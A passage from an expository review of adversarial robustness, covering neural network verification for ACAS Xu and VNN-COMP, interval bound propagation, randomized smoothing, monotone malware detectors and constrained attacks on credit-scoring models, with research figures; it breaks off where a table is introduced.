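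This can still take a very long time. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. But Reluplex answered each of eight simple questions about two of the networks in at most 93 seconds. None of the five general-purpose solvers they tried answered more than three of the eight, with a limit of four hours per question.

### Proofs, counterexamples and timeouts

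The researchers checked ten properties, some on most of the networks and some on only one. The times below are totals for the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
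| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 8 and 3 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

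Reluplex also proved the remaining three properties, each for a single network, and one of those proofs took 50 hours.

The 35 failures of the second property were judged acceptable. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away, and the property was too strict to allow this. The failure in the last row was a real fault, because the network's advice for that input differed from that of the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. A verifier can find a conflict between a network and a written property, but people have to decide which is wrong.

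Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the inputs could alter one network's advice, using five encounters and five sizes of change. At one encounter, a change of 0.05 could alter the advice but a change of 0.025 could not. At another, no change of the sizes tested could alter the advice, but proving this took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. They could prove robustness for all inputs at once only on small networks, because this requires comparing two copies of the network over the whole range of inputs.

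Even Reluplex's successful proofs could be wrong, because it uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. The researchers monitored the rounding error and corrected for it, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

### What verifiers could do by 2026

Verifiers have become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which the organisers run all submitted verifiers on the same problems. One set still consists of the ten ACAS Xu properties, tested through 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three of the thirteen tools answered all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47. The published times for the overall winner,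 α,β-CROWN, are mostly around two seconds or less.

The best tools run on graphics processors. They first compute rough limits on each unit's output, then split units into cases only where those limits are too loose to settle the question.

The networks in the contest ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was VGG16, an older classifier for full-sized photographs. The winner settled all 18 questions about it, though some of them let the attacker change only one pixel. Two vision transformers, a newer type of network, were harder even though each had fewer than 80,000 parameters. With changes of just 1/255 and 100 seconds per question, the winner settled 123 of 200. The designers had removed the easiest images beforehand, so the success rate on ordinary images would be higher. The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle, because the type of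 network and the set of permitted changes matter at least as much.

Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer questions. The organisers had little chance of catching a false proof, because the designers had also removed the images for which an attack could find an adversarial example. On other problems, where the organisers could check, they penalised ACT for ten incorrect results.

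Errors of this kind were fairly common. NeuralSAT had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, the most of any entry except one with a bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The winner had one such result. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool. On a set of 100 problems built from networks that encode logic puzzles with known answers, a deliberately simple verifier got 14 wrong. The organisers would eventually like to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, anyone who relies on a certificate also relies on the verifier having no bugs.

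### Networks trained to be easy to verify

Splitting units into cases is slow, so a developer may prefer a network that can be checked without it. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network with an interval certain to contain it and passes the intervals through the layers.

In the two-unit network, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Unit A therefore lies between 0.7 and 1.1. The sum inside unit B lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so its output lies between 0 and 0.3. The lowest possible score is the lowest A minus the highest B minus 0.5:

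0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1.

This is below zero, so the method gives no certificate, although splitting into cases proved that the decision is safe. The method calculates each unit's interval separately, even though both units depend on the same inputs. A reaches its minimum when x₁ is 0.4 and B reaches its maximum when x₁ is 0.6, so no single input can produce both. If the attacker may shift each input by only 0.05, the intervals are narrower and the lowest score is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, which is enough for a certificate.

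In a network with many layers, this slack accumulates. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, accept that the bounds can be quite weak for networks in general, but find that a network can adapt to them if its training loss includes them. For instance, the network in the example could be replaced by a single unit that computes 2x₂, with 0.5 subtracted afterwards. The score for the original input is still 0.3, but the interval for shifts of 0.1 now runs from 0.1 to 0.5, so the decision is certified. Training with interval bounds favours networks like this, in which large terms don't cancel each other out. It presumably also rules out some networks that would have classified ordinary images better.

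Ladner and colleagues list results for six networks trained with a later version of this method, which they describe as state of the art. Four were trained on CIFAR-10 and two on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For each network, α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images.

| Network and permitted change | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in time |
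| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wider network | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wider network | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier finished a proof. An image without an answer counts as a failure, even if the network's decision is safe. At 2/255, the true robust accuracy of the narrower CIFAR-10 network therefore lies between 66.0% and 72.6%, and that of the wider one between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wider network may well be more robust, but the verifier was too slow to determine this. The 2,994 unanswered questions alone, at 1,000 seconds each, took about 35 days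 of computing.

The figures for 8/255 can be compared with the results of adversarial training because the data and the permitted changes are the same. The best adversarially trained network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and an accuracy of 73.71% under the strongest known attack. The best certified network in the table has a clean accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy of 35.49%. Although 73.71% is an upper limit on accuracy under attack and 35.49% is a lower limit, the adversarially trained network classifies more images correctly under the strongest known attack than the certified network does under no attack. Someone who needs a working image classifier would choose the certified network only if they valued the proof very highly.

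Certified training has improved, though, and this network has higher clean and certified accuracy than the provably robust entry on RobustBench. The loss is much smaller if the attacker is weaker, as the rows for 2/255 show.

### Voting over noisy copies

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier without analysing the network. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the base classifier on all of them and returns the class with the most votes. The noise for each colour value is drawn separately from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

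Suppose that the base classifier gives the top class to a noisy copy with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Then no change to the input of length less than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the decision of the smoothed classifier. Length here means the ℓ2 norm, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

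Cohen and colleagues prove the guarantee by finding the base classifier that would be worst for the defender. The attacker's change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies in one direction. The defender knows only that at least 99% of the original cloud received the top class. The top class loses votes fastest if the remaining 1% all lies beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. This boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the original input. A change of length 0.5 moves the cloud one standard deviation towards it, and the top class still gets at least 91% of the votes. After a change of length 1.0 it gets at least 63%, and its share can fall to 50% only when the length reaches 1.16.

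No better formula is possible without more information about the base classifier. For any change longer than R, Cohen and colleagues can construct a base classifier that has the same probabilities but whose smoothed decision flips under that change.

The main attraction of randomised smoothing is that its formula makes no assumptions about the network's size or design. In 2019, it was the only certified defence shown to work on full-sized ImageNet photographs. But the base classifier has to recognise very noisy pictures. With σ = 0.5 on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the noise has a typical length of 194, while the certificate covers changes of length up to 1.16.

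### The price of each vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the operator has to estimate it by sampling, and a certificate from randomised smoothing therefore always has some risk of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues point out that the operator can make this risk as small as they like by taking more samples.

If the operator accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk that a certificate is wrong, 688 noisy copies that all receive the same class are enough to establish that p is at least 0.99, because a class with a lower probability would win 688 votes in a row less than once in a thousand tries. If some copies receive a different class, more copies are needed, and 9,930 votes out of 10,000 would be just about enough. Larger radii quickly require far more copies, and even 100,000 unanimous votes would only raise the radius from 1.16 to about 1.9.

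A verifier checks the network before it goes into use, at least for known inputs, so the network then runs at its normal speed. A smoothed classifier has to classify many noisy copies of every new input and take a vote. It needs fewer copies if it only has to return a class without a certificate, but an attacker can move an input near the edge of the certified radius, where the top class may have only slightly more than half of the votes. A vote over few copies could then produce the wrong winner, so the operator has to use more copies or let the system abstain.

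A larger σ allows a larger radius but lowers clean accuracy, because the added noise destroys more of the picture. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% for changes of length 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. For length 1.0, the figures were 37% and 57%, and for length 3.0 they were 12% and 44%. Later work has improved on these results, but the trade-off remains.

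These figures can't be compared with robust accuracy under the 8/255 or 4/255 rules, because the permitted changes are different. A change of length 1.0 could alter one colour value by the full 255, or a thousand values by 8 each. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74. That is outside the radius of 1.16, although a person would hardly notice it.

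### Attackers who leave the certified set

An attacker has no reason to stay within the set of inputs that the proof covers. A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels takes up less than 1% of a 224-by-224 photograph. If it changes each colour value beneath it by half the range, the change has a length of about 17. That is far beyond any radius that Cohen and colleagues report, so the certificate would still be correct but would not cover the change.

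In several problem sets in the verification contest, researchers try to describe more realistic changes. In one, the attacker may move or turn a camera in a room, which changes the pictures. The winner settled 99 of the 100 questions, with 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples. But the permitted movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, and a robot's camera would presumably shake by more than that.

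Text is harder still, since there is no obvious way to measure the size of a change. Another set in the contest deals with small classifiers that could filter the questions people put to a chatbot, such as requests for medical advice. Its designers generated variants of each sentence by altering characters, words or the whole phrasing. They converted each variant into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around the results. Contestants had to determine whether the classifier gives the same correct answer everywhere in the box. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662, even though the designers had trained the classifiers adversarially on such boxes. It is unclear what either figure means for real users. Many points in a box correspond to no sentence, so some of the counterexamples may be harmless. A user may also phrase the question in a way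 that falls outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

The ACAS Xu proofs have a similar gap. They concern the advice a network gives at one moment, while safety depends on what happens as two aircraft respond to successive advice. In a report on a separate competition for control systems that contain neural networks, Sasaki (2026) draws the same distinction between VNN-COMP, which covers the properties of a network alone, and the other competition, which covers the behaviour of the whole system over time. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the advice prevents collisions.

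In some systems, there is no sensible limit to set on the size of an attacker's changes. A malware author can add any amount of harmless content to a file, so a certificate that covers only small changes gives little protection. A proof of robustness has to rely on the model's structure instead. For example, a monotone model can guarantee that adding content never lowers a file's malware score.

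## Malware detectors that cannot be evaded by adding content

Malware authors can't easily remove the code that does the harm, but they can easily add material, because a program file can hold sections that never run and victims don't inspect the file to see whether it still looks natural. Static detectors, which examine a file without running it, can therefore be evaded in the same way that spammers evaded filters by padding messages with innocent words. If a monotone detector would flag a file, no amount of added content will prevent it from doing so.

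### Why added content cannot help

Suppose a detector describes each file by a list of features, each of which is 1 if the file has some property and 0 if it doesn't. Write x ≤ x′ if no feature is larger in x than in x′. The scoring function f is monotone if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

The detector flags a file when its score reaches a threshold τ. If it flags the original malware x, then f(x) ≥ τ. An attacker who can only raise features produces a file x′ with x ≤ x′, so f(x′) ≥ f(x) ≥ τ, and the detector flags that file too. This holds even for a white-box attacker and for changes of any size. The guarantee does not cover malware that the detector missed in its original form.

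A hypothetical malware detector scores programs on four features. It adds 3 points if a program rewrites many files and 2 if the program contacts an unfamiliar server. It subtracts 2 points for help texts and 2 for a common graphics library, both typical of harmless software. It flags any program that scores 3 or more. A monotone version of the detector gives help texts and the graphics library a weight of zero.

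| File | Ordinary detector | Monotone detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ransomware with the first two features | 5, flagged | 5, flagged |
| The same ransomware with help texts and the library added | 1, passed | 5, flagged |
| A legitimate backup program with all four features | 1, passed | 5, flagged |

The last two files have identical features, so no detector limited to these four features could tell them apart. The developer needs another feature that the attacker can't fake, such as whether the file lacks a well-known company's digital signature. If that feature adds 4 points and the threshold rises to 6, both versions of the ransomware score 9 and the backup program still scores 5. A monotone detector can therefore use evidence that a file is harmless, but only if attackers can't fake it. Without such evidence, the detector also flags any legitimate program that has all the features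 of a flagged file.

### Sorting features by what they cost to change

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to Windows programs in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. They assessed whether an attacker could easily raise the value of each kind of feature, lower it, do both or do neither. They dropped features that an attacker could easily change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts. About 100,000 of the original 200,000 features remained.

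The researchers also redefined some features to make them fit. A program can declare a library in its file or load it while running, and an attacker can easily switch between the two, so they merged the two features. They recorded a missing trusted signature as 1, as in the example, because a signature is easy to remove but hard to obtain.

Their data covered 1.1 million programs and 5.7 million scans from 2011 to 2014, collected by VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. A program counted as malicious if at least four products flagged it. For each of five dates, the researchers trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. On average, an ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% of the malware and wrongly flagged 0.9% of harmless programs. The monotone detector caught 61.9%, with 1.0% false positives. Incer and colleagues call the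 difference of about 13 points the cost of security. The monotone detector also used fewer features, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from the monotonicity constraint.

Running a monotone detector alongside an ordinary one, and flagging any program that either one detects, recovers most of the loss. One such pair caught 73% of malware at about 1% false positives, nearly as much as an ordinary detector alone. The monotone detector caught 56% by itself, and an attacker can't hide any of those programs by only adding content, even if he fools the ordinary detector completely. The 56% figure depends on the researchers having correctly judged how hard different changes are for attackers to make.

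### Networks without negative weights

A simple way to make a model monotone is to forbid negative weights. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) did this by setting any negative weight to zero after each training step. Features typical of harmless files then no longer contribute to the score, although they still help to set the threshold during training.

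The researchers trained two detectors on 2 million files and tested them on 80,000. One, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. The other is a logistic regression that adds up weights for particular six-byte sequences. The attacker had white-box access and could add any amount of content to an unused section of the file.

| Detector | Malware caught, no attack | Share of alarms that were correct | Malware that evaded after additions |
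| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MalConv | 97.2% | 91.3% | 95.4% |
| MalConv, non-negative | 88.8% | 90.8% | 0.6% |
| Byte sequences | 98.7% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Byte sequences, non-negative | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0% |

The constraint made both detectors miss more malware, but their alarms were about as reliable as before. Together with the published accuracies, these figures imply that all four detectors wrongly flagged between 7% and 10% of harmless files. That is far too many for a product, and Fleshman and colleagues note that they lacked the data antivirus companies have. On two collections of email, the same constraint stopped attacks that added innocent words, but accuracy fell from 96.5% to 82.6% on one and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the other.

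In theory, no file should have evaded the non-negative MalConv by adding content. The 0.6% that did were able to because of the padding that brings short files up to a fixed length. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the network had learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware, and added content replaced some of that padding. Fleshman and colleagues proposed changing the network so that padding has no effect on the score.

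*Mal2GCN* (2021) cites several later studies that evaded the non-negative MalConv by appending content. It attributes this weakness to the network's first layer, which converts each byte into a list of learned numbers. This conversion isn't monotone, so restricting the weights doesn't make the whole detector monotone.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state two requirements: the attacker's changes must never lower a feature, and the classifier must be monotone in those features. They also prove the converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features, so in principle monotonicity need not reduce accuracy. But their proof builds the transformation from the robust detector's own scores, so it doesn't show developers how to find such features.

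### Monotone models in Microsoft's antivirus

Microsoft put its first monotone models into the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus in late 2018, citing the work of Incer's group. It later reported that three were in use alongside its ordinary models. The company acknowledges that they catch less malware overall, but says that each month, on an average of 200,000 devices, one of them blocks malware that its other models miss. It gives no false-positive rate for them, and the number of extra detections doesn't measure how well the models would withstand an attacker who targets them.

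Microsoft feeds the outputs of all its models into a final model that makes the decision. A rule that flags a file whenever either detector does would preserve the monotone detector's guarantee, but a final model doesn't automatically do so. If it lets a benign score from an ordinary detector outweigh a malicious score from a monotone one, attackers could again evade detection by adding content.

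Microsoft's main example is LockerGoga, ransomware that carried a valid digital signature. Attackers have obtained certificates for other malware by posing as legitimate businesses. Microsoft's monotone models therefore ignore signatures. Incer and colleagues had instead accepted signatures from a short list of well-known companies. This would exclude malware signed by a newly invented business, but not malware signed with a key stolen from a listed company. Ignoring signatures removes that risk but also discards evidence that could have cleared legitimate programs.

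### Adversarial training and other defences under realistic file changes

Researchers have also tried adversarial training on malware, but *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that earlier attempts drastically increased false positives. Its own method, certified training, guarantees correct decisions when an attacker inserts or deletes a limited number of parts of a PDF. The detector had 99.74% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.56%, compared with less than 0.1% for the best ordinary detectors. For three types of change, the guarantee held for an average of 92.27% of the malicious test files. Attackers who ignored the limits could still evade the detector, but they needed up to 21 times as many changes as they did to evade the detectors used for comparison.

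Gimenez and colleagues compared several defences on Windows programs, using eight black-box attacks that change real files without breaking them. They ran each attack for up to 60 seconds on 200 malicious files that the detector had caught. Some detectors used EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. Others used 40 features that the researchers chose because attackers would find them hard to lower. All the detectors in the table are boosted trees. The detection quality column gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one.

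| Features and defence | Detection quality | Files that resisted all eight attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EMBER, no defence | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER, monotone | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| EMBER, adversarial training | 97.6% | about 95% |
| EMBER without features that attacks had lowered | 93.8% | 100% |
| The same features, monotone | 86.7% | 100% |
| 40 chosen features, no further defence | 92.3% | 99.0% |
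| 40 chosen features, monotone | 76.2% | 100% |

The monotone constraint was useless on the full EMBER set because many of its features can decrease when an attacker adds content. For example, one character's share of a file's text falls when an attacker adds other characters. Choosing suitable features helped much more, even without the constraint.

Adversarial training offered the best balance in this test, without reducing detection quality. The result rests on 1,033 altered files and attacks from a single software package, so a different attack might do better. The monotone detector with 40 chosen features has a proof that covers untried attacks, but its detection quality is 16 points lower than with the same features and no constraint. That is a large loss if the alternative already resists 99% of attacks, unless the attacker is likely to be much more persistent than the attacks in these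 tests.

Adversarial training on raw files takes a lot of computation. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) left it out of a comparison of 30 Windows detectors because the fastest published method had taken 5.7 days to make three passes over fewer than 300,000 files. Boosted trees with EMBER features trained on about 600,000 files in four minutes, not counting the time to extract the features.

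Those trees also ranked first for robustness. The researchers replaced parts of malicious files or added content, up to several megabytes, and scored each detector from 0 to 1 by how much malware it still caught as the changes grew. The trees scored 0.80, the best neural network 0.79 and MalConv 0.18. That best network reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, so it may not have read much of the added content.

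Versions of that network that take a vote over noisy copies or pieces of a file scored only 0.45 to 0.62, although designers use these methods to obtain certificates. The test favoured these versions, because the researchers lacked the computing time to attack them directly and instead reused files made to fool other detectors. Ponte and colleagues suggest that pieces of harmless programs added to the malware produce votes to classify it as harmless. The benchmark includes no monotone detector, so it doesn't show how one would have ranked.

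### Drift and features that appear after training

Malware also changes over time, and the guarantee covers only malware that the detector catches, so it covers less as detection falls. Incer and colleagues trained a monotone detector on scans up to March 2013. It caught 57% of malware at first, with 1.0% false positives, but on files from June 2014 it caught 44%, with 4.6% false positives. The ordinary detector's detection rate fell from 68% to 47%, and its false positives rose from 0.9% to 3.8%. By then both detectors needed retraining, and the ordinary detector's lead in detection had shrunk from 11 percentage points to 3.

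The problem arises partly because detectors usually work from a list of features fixed at training time. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) studied Android apps, describing each by text strings such as the permissions it requests. In their data, 85% of the distinct strings from the test period never occurred in the training year. An ordinary detector ignores such strings, however suspicious they look.

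The MalSets detector uses a general language encoder to turn every string, old or new, into a list of numbers. For each position in the list, it keeps only the largest value found anywhere in the app, and a monotone classifier scores the result. Suppose a malicious string gives 0.9 at some position and an added harmless one gives −0.8. Their sum would be 0.1, but the maximum stays at 0.9. Adding strings can't lower the maxima, so it can't lower the score, even though the encoder is not monotone.

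Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on Google Play apps over 30 months. None of the five families of attack they tried, from black-box to white-box, evaded it, and they report that it matches the best detectors on unaltered apps. If others confirm this, much of the accuracy loss in earlier monotone detectors came from poor features and could have been avoided. MalSets would still flag a legitimate app that contains every string of a flagged one.

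### Attackers who remove or disguise features

The proofs assume that the attacker only adds content. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also remove or obfuscate features, but leave both out of scope. Fleshman and colleagues likewise exclude packing, which hides a program's contents until it runs. Packing can lower the values of many static features at once, so a monotone detector may give the file a lower score.

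One answer is to monitor the program as it runs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the constraint to the log of a program's actions, so new entries can never lower the score and an attacker can't evade detection by adding harmless activity. But some malware recognises a test environment and delays or suppresses its malicious actions, so the log never records them. Monitoring on the user's own machine makes this evasion harder, though the malware may do damage before its score reaches the threshold.

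Commercial products generally combine these methods. They run quick checks against known malware first, then a static model, and analyse behaviour, which is slow, only for files that are still in doubt. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* and found that attackers who knew more about it evaded it more often and also slowed it down. Training the later stages only on files that the earlier ones had left undecided saved computing time but made the system easier to evade. The researchers attacked only the first two stages because they knew of no effective tools for disguising a program's behaviour. The results therefore don't show how well the last stage would resist an attacker who had such a tool.

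## Credit scoring: testing and training against misreported applications

A loan application reaches the lender's model as a row of tabular data, with a number or category for income, debts, the purpose of the loan and so on. An applicant who wants to fool the model has less freedom than someone attacking an image classifier, who may change every pixel slightly, or a malware author, who can add almost anything to a file. She cannot change the entries that come from a credit register, and some of the others have to be consistent with each other. A false entry can also lead the lender to reject her application or result in a fraud charge.

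### Attacks that produce possible applications

An attack that ignores these limits tends to produce rows that could never occur. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) tested HopSkipJumpAttack, which searches for adversarial examples using only the model's decisions. Without constraints, the attack gave a categorical feature values as high as 247,739, which match no category. A constrained version used only real categories and took little longer.

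Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, devised a small formal language for stating such limits. One of their test cases was a set of loans from Lending Club, an American company that began as a marketplace where private investors funded personal loans. They listed 19 features that an attacker can't change, 94 limits on the range of a value, and 10 relations between features. One relation gives the monthly instalment I for a loan of L over T months at a monthly interest rate R:

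I = L·R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of about $332 over 36 months, or about $222 over 60. If an attack changes the term from 36 months to 60 but leaves the instalment at $332, the result is a loan that the lender doesn't offer.

The researchers turned each constraint into a penalty, which is zero if the application satisfies the constraint and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. In the example, the penalty would be 110 before any scaling. Their first attack, C-PGD, is a version of projected gradient descent that tries to increase the model's loss minus the penalties. It then repairs any violated constraints that gradient steps can't fix. The second, MoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm. It starts with copies of the real application, which satisfies all the constraints, and repeatedly combines and mutates them. It keeps the versions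 that do best at causing a misclassification, staying close to the original, and satisfying the constraints.

The tests used 4,000 applications that a neural network should refuse. Ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) fooled the network on 22.2% of them, but every altered application was impossible, so its real success rate was zero. C-PGD succeeded on 9.85% and MoEvA2 on 97.48%. Against a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, MoEvA2 succeeded on 41.51%.

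Simonetto and colleagues then retrained models on possible adversarial examples. This cut the success rate of C-PGD, a gradient attack, to 2.70%, but MoEvA2 still succeeded on 85.20% of the loan applications. A lender who tested the retrained model only with C-PGD would have thought it safe.

*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) had a co-author at the bank BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg. According to SnT, the University of Luxembourg's research centre for computer security, the bank's automated scoring tool was the first target of the collaboration. Later work drew from it the lesson that an attacker may also have to get past an employee, who can stop an application that looks odd even if the model accepts it.

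### Stronger attacks and the current benchmarks

C-PGD was a weak test because it used a fixed schedule of step sizes and could get stuck among impossible inputs. Some early attacks on image classifiers were weak for similar reasons. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) built a version that sets its own step size, as APGD does, repairs the application after every step, and tries a random starting point as well. Their full attack, CAA, runs this version first, then MoEvA2 on the remaining applications. It was up to five times faster than MoEvA2 alone.

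The table shows how five types of neural network performed on the Lending Club data. Each percentage is the share of applications the model refused, out of those it should have refused.

| Network | Unaltered | Under C-PGD | Under CAA | Unaltered, after adversarial training | Under CAA, after adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
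| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All five networks appeared perfectly robust against the older attack, but the newer one defeated four of them almost completely. Adversarial training worked very well for two networks and hardly at all for a third. It ruined the other two, including TabNet, which after retraining refused none of the applicants it should have refused. A lender therefore can't assume that adversarial training will work on its own model. The two successes also need further checking, because refusing more applicants of every kind would improve a network's score on this measure, and the table doesn't show whether that happened.

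*TabularBench*, a public benchmark for tabular models, uses CAA as its attack and includes seven methods for making models more robust. *FraudBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for financial data, measures how conclusions about robustness change with the way the test is run. The effect can be large, as in the table above, where switching the attack took one network from 68.3% to zero.

### Misreporting and real improvement

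These attacks limit the distance between the true application and the false one. Applicants presumably care more about what a lie costs them and what they gain by it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues put this into a model in *Strategic Classification*, a paper from 2016. The lender announces a rule f. An applicant with true features x then submits whichever x′ gives her the most after costs:

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

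where f is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and c is the cost of submitting x′ when the truth is x. The lender knows that applicants will do this and picks the rule that leads to the most correct decisions. The correct decision is the one that fits x, whatever the applicant submits.

The hypothetical lender from the first section approves an application if 2·income + tenure − 3·debt is at least 0. Suppose approval is worth 1 to every applicant, overstating income by δ carries an expected penalty of 3δ, and understating debt by δ carries an expected penalty of 6δ. The expected penalty per point of score gained is then 1.5 for income and 2 for debt, so applicants who lie do so about income. The applicant with a true score of −0.4 needs 0.4 more points, which carries an expected penalty of 0.6. This is less than the value of approval, so she lies and gets the loan.

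Applicants will lie to raise their scores by up to 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If the lender raises the bar to 0.67, applicants with true scores below 0 won't lie because they would need a larger increase, while those with higher scores can still get over the bar. Every decision is then correct, but applicants with true scores between 0 and 0.67 have to lie to get loans they deserve. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller et al., 2019) shows that this burden on qualified people grows as the institution makes its rule harder to game.

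The model assumes that x stays the same, but an applicant can change x itself by paying off a debt or taking a second job, and the lender should want her to do so. Some cases fall between lying and improving. For example, she can ask her bank for a higher credit card limit, which reduces the share of the limit she is using. This raises her score under many scoring models without any lie, but she is no better able to repay.

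To tell these cases apart, a lender has to know which features cause repayment and which are only correlated with it. Miller, Milli and Hardt argued in 2020 that no rule can reliably encourage improvement unless its designer has solved this causal problem. Adversarial training does not solve it, because it keeps the original outcome for every altered application and so treats every change as misreporting. A model trained this way may discount real improvements in an applicant's finances.

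### Four attacks on 396,030 loans

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test so far of adversarial training on loan data. They used 396,030 Lending Club loans, about a fifth of which borrowers had failed to repay, and trained three kinds of model to predict repayment: a logistic regression, an ordinary neural network, and a transformer.

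The attacks could change only what the researchers considered manipulable. This included annual income, the ratio of debt payments to income, the balance on credit cards and similar accounts, and the share of the credit limit in use. The researchers also counted the loan's purpose and the zip code as manipulable, though only one of the attacks changed those. There were four attacks:

- The one-step gradient attack shifts each of the four numbers by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
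- Projected gradient descent works within the same limit but takes 40 steps.
- DeepFool looks for the smallest change that takes the application across the line between refusal and approval.
- Random corruption, or salt-and-pepper noise, pushes some numbers to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories.

The researchers trained six versions of each model: one on unaltered data, one with each of the four attacks, and one with a mixture of them. They altered 20% of the training data for the five adversarial versions. They then tested every version on unaltered loans and under each attack, which gives 90 combinations.

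The main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), as in the comparison of malware detectors. In credit scoring, it is the chance that a random borrower who repays scores higher than a random one who defaults. Random scores would give 0.5. Suppose three borrowers who repay score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two who default score 0.6 and 0.2. The borrower who repays scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the defaulter with 0.6 lies and raises his score to 0.8, he overtakes the borrower with 0.7, and the AUC falls to 4/6, or 0.67.

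Models trained on unaltered data had an AUC of about 0.90, which fell to between 0.855 and 0.878 under the attacks. In an earlier trial where any feature could be changed, gradient attacks of the same strength reduced it to 0.78 and 0.74. Most of that larger drop therefore came from changes to entries that the researchers thought an applicant couldn't alter.

The fall still matters to a lender, because in each test set of about 62,600 loans the transformer approved 1,270 more bad loans under the one-step attack and 3,126 more under DeepFool.

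The next table gives the transformer's AUC. It omits projected gradient descent because the results were almost the same as those of the one-step attack.

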